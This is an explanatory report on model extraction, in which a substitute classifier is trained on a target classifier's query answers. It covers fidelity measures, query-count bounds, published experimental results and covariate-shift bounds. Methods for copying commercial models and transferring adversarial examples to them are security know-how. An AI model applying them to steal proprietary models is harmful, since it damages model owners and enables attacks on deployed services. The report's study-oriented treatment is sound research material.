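# Imitating a Classifier from Few Queries: Why Substitute Models Overfit and How Data Augmentation Helps

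## Copying a classifier from its answers

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, it might sort photographs of road signs by type of sign, or loan applications into accept and reject. Anyone who can send inputs to a classifier and read its answers can train a second classifier on those answers, and the second will tend to behave like the first. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, whether or not the owner consents. Security researchers mostly study the case without consent, which they call model extraction or model stealing. The classifier being imitated is the *target model*, and the one trained on its answers is the *substitute model*.

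The imitator sees only the target's answers to its queries. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to trained models, typically charging per query, through an interface that returns predictions and hides the model's design (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*). *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) is an early paper on copying models through such services.

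### How a classifier learns

A classifier for handwritten digits might take as input a 28 by 28 grid of pixel brightnesses, which is 784 numbers, and output ten scores, one for each digit. The scores are positive and add up to one, and the digit with the highest score is the classifier's label for the image. The classifier computes these scores using a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, often millions of them in a neural network.

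Training is the search for good parameter values. The developer collects examples, each an input $x_i$ with its true label $y_i$, and picks a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. The common choice for classifiers is the cross-entropy loss. With one true label per example it is the negative logarithm of the score that the model $F$, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the true class, averaged over the $n$ examples:

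$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log F_{y_i}(x_i;\theta)$$

A score of 0.9 for the right digit gives a loss of about 0.11, and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. For each small batch of examples, the training program calculates whether to raise or lower each parameter to reduce the loss, then changes the parameters slightly. It repeats this many thousands of times.

The loss depends only on the $n$ examples, so two parameter settings that give the same scores on those inputs have the same loss, however much their scores differ on other images. The model's scores on other images depend on its architecture, its starting values and the order of the training examples. A model has overfitted if it fits its own examples closely but does much worse on other inputs.

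### The imitation loop

Imitation changes one ingredient of this recipe. The labels come from the target, so the imitator needs no one who knows the truth. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) puts the task as a minimisation, where $y_i$ is now the target's answer to input $x_i$, $m$ is the number of inputs sent and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss such as cross-entropy:

$$\theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathcal{L}(x_i, y_i, \theta)$$

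In practice the work runs in a loop:

1. The imitator chooses some inputs. The natural inputs in hand at the start, such as photographs or scanned digits, form the seed set.
2. The imitator sends each input to the target and records the answer. One input together with its answer is a query, and the largest number of queries the imitator may make is the query budget.
3. The imitator trains the substitute on the recorded pairs.
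4. If budget remains, the imitator collects or computes further inputs and goes back to the second step.

In an early experiment, described in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) wrote each digit from 0 to 9 ten times on a laptop trackpad. They sent the 100 images to MetaMind's hosted digit classifier, which returned only a label for each, and trained a first substitute on those labels. Then they computed one altered version of every image, had the classifier label those too, and retrained the substitute. Repeating these steps doubled the number of images each time, so six rounds turned 100 images into 6,400.

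How much an imitator learns from a query depends on what the answer contains. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes five kinds of answer, from least to most informative: the label alone, the label with its score, the few highest-scoring classes with their scores, the scores of all classes, and the logits, which are the raw numbers from which the model computes its scores. For a badly written 4, the label alone would be "4", but the full scores might be 0.55 for 4 and 0.43 for 9, from which the imitator can also learn that the image lies close to the border between the two classes. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reviews 44 papers on copying image classifiers, and every paper that compared scores with labels got better substitutes from scores.

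### Who copies, and what they want from the copy

Owners copy their own models to make smaller versions. A small network, the student, learns from the outputs of a large network, the teacher, which is costly to run. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the benign counterpart of model stealing, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes it as routine among leading AI companies, which sell the smaller versions to customers. An owner usually has the original training data and can query the teacher as often as the hardware allows, while everyone else has to limit their queries.

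Auditors are much more constrained. In *RECAST*, Zhao, Krieger and colleagues (2026) consider an auditor who wants to know whether an opaque decision system, such as one that approves loans, treats men and women or different racial groups differently. The auditor rebuilds the system from its decisions and examines the reconstruction. The auditor has only a fixed batch of past decisions and cannot query the target further, so the loop stops after one pass.

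In a joint advisory on distillation, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese AI companies of copying American competitors' language models without permission.

The last group wants a substitute model to study. Papernot and colleagues wanted to create adversarial examples, images altered slightly so that a classifier misreads them but a person does not. Their methods for computing the alterations require the model's parameters, which MetaMind did not disclose. So they computed the alterations on their substitute and sent the altered images to the target. They trained the substitute on a set expanded from 150 images in the standard digit collection, and the target misread 84% of the altered digits.

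Jagielski and colleagues call the competitor's motive theft and the last motive reconnaissance, and each requires a different kind of copy. A thief wants right answers, so it does no harm if the substitute corrects the target's mistakes. An auditor may need the substitute to reproduce those mistakes, because an auditor may be looking for errors that fall mainly on one group of applicants.

### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

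Jagielski and colleagues turn these goals into three definitions. The target gives input $x$ the scores $T(x)$ and the label $t(x)$, which is the class with the highest score. The substitute gives it the scores $S(x)$ and the label $s(x)$.

*Accuracy* is the probability that the substitute gives the true label $y$, for inputs from the distribution $D_A$ of the task:

$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D_A}\left[\,s(x) = y\,\right]$$

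*Fidelity*, or agreement, is the probability that substitute and target give the same label, for inputs from a stated distribution $D_F$:

$$\text{fidelity} = \Pr_{x\sim D_F}\left[\,s(x) = t(x)\,\right]$$

*Functional equivalence* requires the same output on every input in the whole input space $\mathcal{X}$:

$$S(x) = T(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in \mathcal{X}$$

The first formula does not include the target, and the second does not include the truth. Researchers estimate both quantities by counting over a finite test set. They cannot establish functional equivalence this way, because no sample covers every input. Jagielski and colleagues show that deciding whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard even when the parameters of both are known, so no known method does it quickly for every pair.

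Equivalence is also the most that an outside observer could achieve. In a common type of neural network, doubling every weight leading into a neuron, together with its bias, and halving every weight leading out changes no output. The observer therefore cannot tell from the answers which of many parameter settings the owner has. Jagielski and colleagues also argue that substitutes trained on answers reach a limit on fidelity short of equivalence.

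A substitute can be more accurate than another but have lower fidelity, meaning it agrees with the target less often. In an example with 100 test images, the target labels 90 correctly. Substitute A reproduces 86 of those correct answers, repeats 2 of the target's 10 mistakes and corrects the other 8, so its accuracy is 94% and its fidelity is 88%. Substitute B reproduces 88 of the correct answers, repeats 9 of the mistakes and corrects the other one, so its accuracy is 89% and its fidelity is 97%.

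| Model | Accuracy | Right together with the target | Fidelity to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Substitute A | 94% | 86% | 88% |
| Substitute B | 89% | 88% | 97% |

Substitute A classifies images more accurately than the target it learned from, but it copies the target less closely than substitute B does. A substitute that classified all 100 images correctly would have a fidelity of 90%, because it would disagree with the target on the 10 images the target gets wrong. The middle column shows what Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber call joint accuracy. Subtracting it from fidelity gives the number of mistakes the substitute shares with the target, which is 2 for A and 9 for B.

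The two accuracies also don't determine fidelity. If the target scores 90% and the substitute 94%, fidelity can be anywhere from 84% to 96%. Out of every 100 images, both must be right on at least 84, so they agree on those, and the substitute must be right on at least 4 that the target gets wrong, so they disagree on those.

### Fidelity to the target, on which inputs?

Fidelity depends on $D_F$, the distribution of inputs on which the substitute is meant to match the target, called the *deployment distribution*. A thief cares about the ordinary inputs that customers send, while someone crafting adversarial examples cares about slightly altered ones, where the two models may agree far less. The inputs the imitator asked about come from the *query distribution*, which can be quite different from the deployment distribution. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) similarly allows agreement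 to be judged on a different distribution from the one used for fitting, in the case of simple models that researchers fit around a single prediction to explain it.

Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, measured how much the result depends on the choice of test images. They trained substitutes starting from 100 seed images, with a budget of 102,400 queries, and compared each with its target on ordinary test images and on images of random noise. For handwritten digits, substitute and target agreed on 96% of the test images and 60% of the noise. For small colour photographs, they agreed on 24% of the test images and 65% of the noise. These are averages over three runs. Agreement on noise varied by up to 18 points between runs, but the gaps between test images and noise are about twice as large. Someone who saw only the noise figures would conclude that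 the photograph classifier was copied better. A possible reason, which the experiment did not test, is that the target puts most noise images into one or two classes, which is easy to imitate.

A substitute that closely agrees with the original classifier on natural test data may still differ from it on other inputs. The review *SoK* (2026) gives the example of a decision tree, which classifies an input through a branching series of yes-or-no questions. If no test input reaches a certain branch, the fidelity score contains no information about that branch. Only functional equivalence guarantees full fidelity under every input distribution.

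### Four image collections

Most of the evidence on imitation comes from small pictures, which are cheap to train on and to send in bulk. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues counted the collections behind the targets in 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found CIFAR-10 in 38 of them, MNIST in 21 and GTSRB in 13. Results on such collections need not carry over to larger images or to text. Four of them recur:

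- MNIST: 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in greyscale, 28 by 28 pixels.
- GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark: about 50,000 colour photographs of 43 types of road sign, in varying sizes.
- CIFAR-10: 50,000 training and 10,000 test colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, 32 by 32 pixels.
- CINIC-10: a larger collection with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, which lets researchers imitate a CIFAR-10 classifier with related images from another source.

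### A hundred answers

Papernot and colleagues trained their first substitute on 100 trackpad digits, and it classified 18.7% of the MNIST test digits correctly. Blind guessing would get about 10%, and the target was right about 95% of the time. Moshruba and Parsa also began with 100 digits, ten of each, but took them from MNIST itself. Their first substitute agreed with its target on 72% of the test images, which is still far from a copy. The first figure measures accuracy and the second measures fidelity, and the training also differed, so the source of the digits cannot explain the whole gap.

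A set of answers rules out only the classifiers that contradict it. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) examined how much the remaining classifiers can differ. They copied a model that predicts income from US census records, then made thousands of variants of the substitute by randomly switching off a few per cent of its units. Some variants that still agreed closely with the target contradicted the original substitute on 8 to 10% of the people in the data. Because all the variants came from a single substitute, separately trained substitutes might well differ more.

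A network with thousands of parameters usually has little trouble fitting 100 labels from the target classifier, but matching the target on those 100 inputs does not make the network a copy of it.

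## How many queries a copy needs

How many answers would be enough depends on how close the copy has to be and on how many different classifiers the target might be. Learning theorists study this through sample complexity, the smallest number of labelled examples that guarantees a given closeness with a given probability. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, define it for a class $\mathcal{H}$ of possible targets. With $t$ for the target and $s_n$ for the substitute after $n$ queries, their definition is

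$$n(\epsilon,\delta)=\min\Big\{n:\ \inf_{A}\ \sup_{\mu}\ \sup_{t\in\mathcal{H}}\ \Pr\big[\,\Pr_{x\sim\mu}[s_n(x)\neq t(x)]\ge\epsilon\,\big]\le\delta\Big\}$$

The inner probability is the rate at which substitute and target disagree on inputs from the deployment distribution $\mu$, or one minus fidelity. The outer probability is the chance that this rate is at least $\epsilon$. The imitator may use the best strategy $A$, but the guarantee must hold for the worst distribution and the worst target in the class. With $\epsilon = \delta = 0.05$, the imitator wants fidelity above 95% and accepts a 5% risk of missing it.

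### A bound from counting candidates

Suppose the imitator knows that the target is on a finite list $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate classifiers. The imitator draws queries at random from the deployment distribution and takes as the substitute any candidate that agrees with all $n$ answers. The class notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) derive how many queries this takes:

1. Call a candidate bad if it disagrees with the target on more than a share $\epsilon$ of inputs. The chance that a bad candidate agrees with the target on one random query is less than $1-\epsilon$.
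2. The chance that it agrees on all $n$ independent queries is less than $(1-\epsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\epsilon n}$.
3. The list holds at most $|\mathcal{H}|$ bad candidates, so the chance that any of them agrees with every answer is at most $|\mathcal{H}|\,e^{-\epsilon n}$.
4. This is no more than $\delta$ as long as

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) credits the result to a 1984 paper by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant.

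For a classifier with 1,000 on-off settings, there are $2^{1000}$ candidates, so $\ln|\mathcal{H}|$ is about 693. With $\epsilon = \delta = 0.05$, the bound is (693 + 3)/0.05, or about 13,900 queries. That is very few compared with the number of candidates, because doubling the number of candidates adds only 14 queries. Cutting the risk of failure $\delta$ from 5% to 0.1% adds only about 80, but halving the allowed disagreement $\epsilon$ doubles the number of queries.

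The derivation requires that the queries come from the deployment distribution, that the target is on the list, and that the substitute matches every answer. Wang and Dughmi point out that an imitator who knows nothing about the deployment distribution can get no guarantee, because all the inputs that matter might lie away from the queried ones.

### Random queries and chosen queries

An imitator who chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers sometimes needs far fewer queries. The standard example is a target whose inputs are single numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and which answers yes above some threshold and no below it.

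If the imitator queries random inputs, it can set the substitute's threshold at the lowest input that the original classifier labeled yes. The two classifiers then disagree on more than 1% of inputs only if none of the $n$ queries landed in the 1% of inputs just above the true threshold. This has probability $0.99^n$, which drops below 0.05 at 299 queries.

With chosen queries, the imitator can start at 0.5. A yes means that the threshold is lower, so the next query is 0.25, and so on. Each answer in this binary search halves the interval that contains the threshold, so after 7 queries its width is 1/128, or less than 1%. Reaching a disagreement of 0.1% takes about 3,000 random queries or 10 chosen ones. In general, reaching a disagreement of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon$ random queries or $\log(1/\epsilon)$ chosen ones.

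*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) connected this theory to the copying of commercial models. An active learner chooses which examples to have labelled, as does an imitator who can send a service any input. For a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary in $d$ dimensions, the paper cites a similar gap of roughly $d/\epsilon$ random examples against $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ chosen ones, provided the inputs follow a sufficiently regular distribution. In the paper's experiments, about nine cents' worth of queries at Amazon's prices was enough to copy most such classifiers.

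The saving depends on finding queries whose answers rule out a large share of the remaining candidates. Sometimes no such query exists. Suppose a target outputs yes on exactly one of 1,000 points on a line. Almost every query returns no, which rules out only one candidate, so the imitator may need 999 queries. Wang and Dughmi use this argument to show that choosing queries gives no exponential saving for targets that output yes inside an interval and no outside it. Even the best yes-or-no query only halves the list of candidates, so telling $2^{1000}$ candidates apart takes at least 1,000 queries.

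The number of queries also depends on whether the imitator can make up inputs or only pick from a collection. In another example from Wang and Dughmi, the target divides a plane with a straight line, and the imitator's collected points all lie on a curve such as a circle. A line can separate any one of these points from all the others, so an imitator limited to them must again try them one at a time. If the imitator can query any point in the plane, it can locate the line using points off the curve, and again needs only on the order of $\log(1/\epsilon)$ queries. These results assume that the target is in the class and that its answers contain no noise.

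### Worst cases

If nothing is known about the target, the only safe method is to query every input. With $M$ features that can each take $K$ values, there are $K^M$ inputs. A form with ten yes-or-no questions has 1,024 possible inputs, so querying them all is feasible. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, each with 256 brightness levels, so the number of possible inputs is 1,889 digits long.

Copying a target exactly can take billions of queries even when the imitator knows it is a small neural network. Jagielski and colleagues constructed networks with one hidden layer of $3k$ neurons whose output is zero everywhere except inside a small box. Three neurons make a bump over a chosen range of one feature, and the network combines $k$ bumps so that its output is nonzero only where they all overlap. If each feature can take $p$ values, there are $p^k$ possible boxes. A query outside the target's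 box returns zero and rules out at most one possibility, so recovering the function exactly takes on the order of $p^k$ queries, even if the imitator sees the raw logits. With 8-bit pixels and $k = 4$, a network of 12 hidden neurons can require about 4.3 billion queries.

This theorem is about functional equivalence. A substitute that always returns zero would agree with that 12-neuron network on all but one in 4.3 billion inputs, so it would have almost perfect fidelity on uniformly distributed inputs without any queries.

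*On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (Das, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2019) gives a limit on fidelity for deep networks with random weights whose neurons output only +1 or −1. Each random layer pushes two different inputs closer to being at right angles, so after enough layers, the network's output for one input carries almost no information about its outputs for similar inputs.

Their theorem applies to learners in the statistical-query model, which can only request averages over the whole distribution, each correct to within some tolerance, rather than see individual answers. Many common methods, including gradient descent, fit this model. For such a learner to beat a coin flip by a fixed margin on a random network of depth $h$, either the number of averages or their precision must grow exponentially with $h$. Estimating an average to within $\tau$ takes on the order of $1/\tau^2$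 examples, so higher precision requires more queries to the target. Jagielski and colleagues restate the theorem as a requirement for exponentially many samples. *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* (2020) extended the result to more types of neuron.

Das and colleagues also tested this in practice, using random target networks 2 to 20 layers deep, with 512 inputs and 50 neurons per layer. They labelled 10 million random inputs with each target and trained substitutes that had the target's architecture but not its weights. The substitutes learned the shallow targets almost perfectly, but their performance fell to chance as the targets got deeper. Making the substitutes wider or deeper did not noticeably help.

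Learners that use individual answers can avoid this limit. Jagielski and colleagues copied networks with one hidden layer by searching for inputs at which a single neuron switches on, then working out its weights from the change in the logits. Copying a digit classifier with 12,500 parameters took about 150,000 queries, or 12 per parameter, and the copy agreed with the original on every test image. Networks with up to 100,000 parameters also took 12 queries per parameter. The method needs very precise logits and does not work on deeper networks.

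### Why the bounds say little about trained networks

An experiment in copying a photograph classifier shows how loose the counting bound can be. SimpleNet, a small image network, has about 5 million parameters. Stored as 32-bit numbers, they allow up to $2^{160,000,000}$ different networks, so the bound gives about 1.2 billion random queries for a fidelity of 90.6%. Oliynyk and colleagues measured that fidelity after 45,000 queries.

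The bound is correct, but it covers every network that fits the answers, including those that give absurd outputs on all other inputs. Gradient descent rarely finds such networks. Zhao (2026) notes in the deep learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* that such bounds may be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their training data exactly.

The worst cases overstate how many queries a copy usually needs, because deployed networks don't have random weights or respond only inside a hidden box. A trained photograph classifier reacts to regularities in photographs, and the imitator's own images contain many of the same regularities. Jagielski and colleagues note that natural inputs tend to fill only a small part of the input space, which makes fidelity on them much easier to reach than equivalence. So the theorems rule out a method that copies every network with few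 queries, but they don't give a usable number for any particular trained target. To estimate that number, researchers have to train substitutes and measure how closely they match the target.

### Measured fidelity at five budgets

The most systematic measurements come from Oliynyk and colleagues, in *Attackers Can Do Better*. They trained three targets on CIFAR-10:

- SimpleNet, trained from scratch, with an accuracy of 91.8%.
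- ResNet-34, a standard image network with about 21 million parameters, also trained from scratch, with an accuracy of 93.6%.
- Another ResNet-34, which started from weights already trained on the photograph collection ImageNet, with an accuracy of 97.1%.

All three target models returned only a label. The substitutes were a SimpleNet trained from scratch, a pretrained ResNet-34 and a pretrained ResNet-18, which is a smaller version of the same design. The queries came from CIFAR-10, the related collection CINIC-10, or an image generator. The budgets were 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 45,000 queries. The researchers also compared four ways of picking the queries: random sampling, active learning, adding adversarially altered images, and the last two combined.

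The paper reports 180 substitutes per target, one for each combination of three kinds of substitute, three image sources, five budgets and four ways of picking images. Nine of them are duplicates, because active learning with a budget of 45,000 selects the whole collection, as random sampling does. For each image source, the researchers tuned the training settings on 5,000 images kept out of the queries, then measured fidelity on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

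The table gives fidelity for random queries from CIFAR-10. This is the most favourable case for the imitator, because the targets were also trained on CIFAR-10.

| Queries | SimpleNet copying SimpleNet | SimpleNet copying pretrained ResNet-34 | Pretrained ResNet-18 copying pretrained ResNet-34 | Pretrained ResNet-34 copying pretrained ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50.4% | 48.2% | 82.7% | 81.8% |
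| 5,000 | 73.0% | 71.5% | 88.9% | 90.9% |
| 10,000 | 79.9% | 79.3% | 92.3% | 92.7% |
| 20,000 | 86.3% | 85.6% | 94.1% | 95.2% |
| 45,000 | 90.6% | 90.3% | 95.4% | 96.8% |

Every substitute improves with more queries, but each extra query helps less. When SimpleNet copies the pretrained ResNet-34, the first 4,000 extra queries add 23 points and the last 25,000 add about 5. Disagreement with the target roughly halves each time the budget grows four- or fivefold. Jagielski and colleagues found a similar rate with a different CIFAR-10 target that returned all its scores. Their ordinary substitutes reached 53.6% fidelity with 250 queries, 74.0% with 1,000 and 87.4% with 4,000. If the pattern continued, the pretrained ResNet-34 would need around 200,000 queries to get from 96.8% to 98.4% agreement, four times the size of CIFAR-10's training set.

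The number of queries a copy needs depends on where the images come from. With CINIC-10 images, the pretrained ResNet-34's fidelity rose from 75.0% at 1,000 queries to 93.3% at 45,000. It had nearly reached that level with 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, so in this range it needed about four times as many related images as original ones.

### What pretraining supplies

With 1,000 queries, the pretrained ResNet-34 agreed with its target more often than SimpleNet did with 10,000. ResNet-34 had already learned from ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, so its layers could pick out edges, textures and the shapes of many animals and vehicles. It mainly had to learn from the target's answers how those features correspond to ten labels, whereas SimpleNet had to learn the features too, using only the queried images.

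Pretraining reduces the number of plausible candidates in the counting bound. At the extreme, an imitator could freeze the pretrained layers and train only the last one. In a ResNet-34 with ten classes, that layer has 5,130 of the model's about 21 million parameters.

The query budget therefore leaves out much of the information that goes into a copy. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues more generally that the reported success of model extraction is due mostly to data the imitator already has, and notes that active learning research reports smaller savings in comparable settings. Jagielski and colleagues showed on CIFAR-10 that unlabelled images can also substitute for queries.

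The experiment by Oliynyk and colleagues cannot show how much of the gap is due to pretraining, because the two pretrained ResNet substitutes also differ in size and design from SimpleNet, which was not pretrained. The paper cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which substitutes became much less effective without pretrained weights, but the pretraining images in that work overlapped with the target's training data.

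Size made much less difference among the pretrained substitutes. With 1,000 queries, the smaller ResNet-18 did better than ResNet-34 against all three targets, by 1 to 4 points. With 45,000 queries, ResNet-34 did better against all three, by at most 1.4 points. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that an imitator should match the substitute's size to the amount and difficulty of the data. Many earlier papers, however, advised making the substitute at least as complex as the target.

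Pretraining the target also affects how well a substitute copies it. A SimpleNet trained from scratch copied the pretrained ResNet-34 target slightly less well than the ResNet-34 target that was not pretrained, with 90.3% fidelity against 91.4% at the largest budget. With generated images the gap was much wider, 51.0% against 68.3%. The pretrained ResNet-34 substitute showed the opposite pattern on CIFAR-10 images, with 96.8% fidelity to the pretrained target and 93.5% to the other. Copying seems to work better when the substitute and target are both pretrained or both trained from scratch, although the pretrained target is also more accurate, which may partly explain why the pretrained substitute copied it better.

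### What scores add to labels

Substitutes trained on scores outperform those trained on labels by widely varying margins in the published results that Oliynyk and colleagues compiled for CIFAR-10 targets. Atli and colleagues sent 100,000 unrelated photographs and reached 88.2% accuracy with scores and 53.6% with labels. Pal and colleagues sent 10,000 and reached 77.3% fidelity with scores and 64.2% with labels. In another attack with 10,000 unrelated images, the difference was only 2.4 points.

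Scores may help most when the query images are unrelated to the classifier's classes. A classifier trained to recognize only ten kinds of animal and vehicle has to give a photograph of a teapot one of those ten labels, and the label alone reveals little about how the classifier produced it. A very large number of queries does not necessarily make up for missing scores. In one of the compiled attacks, 20 million artificial queries gave the copy an accuracy of 91.3% with scores and 78.7% with labels alone.

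The imitator may not need all the scores. Jagielski and colleagues copied a 1,000-class ImageNet classifier using about 130,000 images. They measured agreement on the five highest-ranked classes, a looser measure than fidelity on the top label. A 50-layer ResNet reached 84.2% agreement when the target returned all 1,000 scores and 84.5% when it returned only the five highest. The same network trained on ImageNet's own labels, without any queries, reached 83.0%.

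## Why a small or skewed query set leads to overfitting

The best fidelity figures so far come from experiments in which the queries and the test images were both CIFAR-10 photographs. Few imitators have queries that similar to the inputs on which the substitute must match the classifier. An imitator may have too few answers, or answers about the wrong kinds of input, and more queries of the same kind mainly solve the first problem.

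### Three parts of the disagreement

Let $Q$ be the query distribution and $D$ the deployment distribution. Let $\mathrm{dis}_P(s)$ be the probability that the substitute $s$ and the target $t$ give different labels to an input from a distribution $P$, which is one minus fidelity on $P$. Let $\widehat{\mathrm{dis}}(s)$ be the share of the $n$ queries on which they differ. Then

$$\mathrm{dis}_D(s)=\underbrace{\widehat{\mathrm{dis}}(s)}_{\text{fitting error}}+\underbrace{\big[\mathrm{dis}_Q(s)-\widehat{\mathrm{dis}}(s)\big]}_{\text{sampling gap}}+\underbrace{\big[\mathrm{dis}_D(s)-\mathrm{dis}_Q(s)\big]}_{\text{shift gap}}$$

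This is always true, because the added terms cancel. The fitting error is usually near zero, since a large network can match every answer it trains on.

The sampling gap is overfitting in the ordinary sense, where the substitute does better on its own queries than on fresh inputs of the same kind. More queries shrink this gap. If the substitute comes from a finite class $\mathcal{H}$ and matches all $n$ answers, doubling $n$ halves the counting bound on $\mathrm{dis}_Q(s)$.

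For a given substitute, the shift gap depends only on how $Q$ and $D$ differ and on where the substitute is wrong, not on the number of queries. More queries from $Q$ can change the gap only by changing the substitute, which they do mostly on the kinds of input $Q$ produces often. If $Q$ never produces some kind of deployment input, drawing more queries from $Q$ will not cover it.

Statisticians call this situation covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes but the right answer to each input stays the same. Imitation clearly fits this definition because the same target classifier labels inputs from both distributions. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a general bound with a similar structure, in which a sampling term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ but a term for the distance between the two distributions does not shrink.

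*StolenLoRA* (2025) copied image classifiers that had been adapted with LoRA, a method of fine-tuning a pretrained model through a small set of added weights. In one test, the substitute was trained on the target's own training data, the best queries an imitator could hope for, so the sampling gap should have been small. The substitute's predictions stayed close to the target's on held-out images from the same task but diverged on CC3M, a general collection of captioned images.

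### Daytime and night-time signs

Suppose a target model classifies photographs of road signs. In deployment, 70% of the photographs are taken in daytime (region A) and 30% at night (region B), but the imitator's own collection is 98% daytime and 2% night. Within each region, the imitator's photographs follow the same distribution as the deployment photographs. The substitute disagrees with the target on 4% of daytime photographs and 40% of night ones.

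| Distribution | Daytime (A) | Night (B) | Disagreement | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query distribution $Q$ | 98% | 2% | 0.98 × 4% + 0.02 × 40% = 4.72% | 95.3% |
| Deployment distribution $D$ | 70% | 30% | 0.70 × 4% + 0.30 × 40% = 14.8% | 85.2% |

If the substitute matches the target on every query, the sampling gap is 4.72 points and the shift gap is 10.08 points. An imitator who tests the substitute on more photographs from the same collection will then measure a fidelity of about 95.3%, which is about ten points higher than the substitute's fidelity in deployment.

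Suppose further queries remove all daytime disagreement but leave night disagreement at 40%. Fidelity on $Q$ rises to 99.2%, and the sampling gap drops to 0.8 points. Fidelity on $D$ rises only to 88%, so the shift gap grows to 11.2 points, and a test on the imitator's own collection overstates fidelity on $D$ by more than before.

In practice the night figure would also improve, but slowly, because a thousand queries from $Q$ include only about 20 night photographs. A thousand from $D$ would include about 300, and getting that many from $Q$ takes about 15,000 queries.

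### Two bounds on the damage

The factor of 15 also appears in the simplest bound. Let $w$ be the largest value of $D(x)/Q(x)$, the ratio of an input's probability at deployment to its probability among the queries. No set of inputs can be more than $w$ times as likely under $D$ as under $Q$. That includes the set on which substitute and target disagree, so

$$\mathrm{dis}_D(s)\le w\cdot \mathrm{dis}_Q(s)$$

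In the example, the ratio is 0.30/0.02 = 15 at night and 0.70/0.98, or about 0.71, by day. The bound is 15 × 4.72%, or 70.8%, against a true disagreement of 14.8%. It is loose because it applies the night ratio to all the disagreement on $Q$. Night photographs make up only 2% of $Q$, so even if the substitute got all of them wrong and the remaining disagreement fell by day, the disagreement on $D$ would be 31.9%.

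To guarantee that disagreement on $D$ stays within a given level, the imitator has to reduce disagreement on $Q$ to $1/w$ of that level. Under the counting bound, this takes $w$ times as many queries, or about 209,000 instead of 13,900 for the classifier with 1,000 on-off settings. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) likewise finds that, for a learnable class, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially in $w$ when the ratio is bounded. If the imitator's collection has no night photographs, $w$ is infinite and there is no guarantee.

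Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a bound that adds a penalty for the shift instead of multiplying by one. In this report's notation, and leaving out the error from estimating the divergence on a finite sample, it is

$$\mathrm{dis}_D(s)\le \mathrm{dis}_Q(s)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(Q,D)+\lambda$$

where

$$\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(Q,D)=\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\Big|\Pr_{x\sim Q}[h(x)\ne h'(x)]-\Pr_{x\sim D}[h(x)\ne h'(x)]\Big|,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\big[\mathrm{dis}_Q(h)+\mathrm{dis}_D(h)\big]$$

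The divergence term is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the substitute's class, between how often the pair disagrees on $D$ and how often it disagrees on $Q$. The term $\lambda$ is the lowest disagreement with the target, summed over both distributions, that any single classifier in the class can achieve. The proof compares the substitute with this best classifier, then compares the best classifier with the target, and adds the divergence term once, when it replaces $D$ with $Q$.

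If the class contains the target, the target is the best classifier and $\lambda$ is zero. Enough queries can then bring $\mathrm{dis}_Q(s)$ close to zero as well, but they do not shrink the divergence term, which depends only on $Q$, $D$ and the class. Ben-David and colleagues also give a simpler bound with a term for the difference between the true labelling rules of the two distributions. In imitation that term is zero for any class, because the same target labels both distributions.

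In the road sign example, the divergence term is 30 − 2 = 28 percentage points if the class is flexible enough to contain two classifiers that differ on exactly the night photographs. With $\lambda = 0$, the bound of Ben-David and colleagues is then 32.7%, less than half the ratio bound. The two bounds are equal when the substitute's disagreement on $Q$ is 2%, and below that the ratio bound is lower. At 0.5% disagreement, for example, the ratio bound is 7.5% and the bound of Ben-David and colleagues is 28.5%.

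A bigger class tends to lower $\lambda$ because it is more likely to contain a classifier close to the target, but it can also raise the divergence term because it contains more pairs of classifiers to compare. A small class risks a large $\lambda$. For example, a tiny network might be able to match the target by day or by night but not both. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that when $\lambda$ is large, adaptation can fail even if the divergence is zero.

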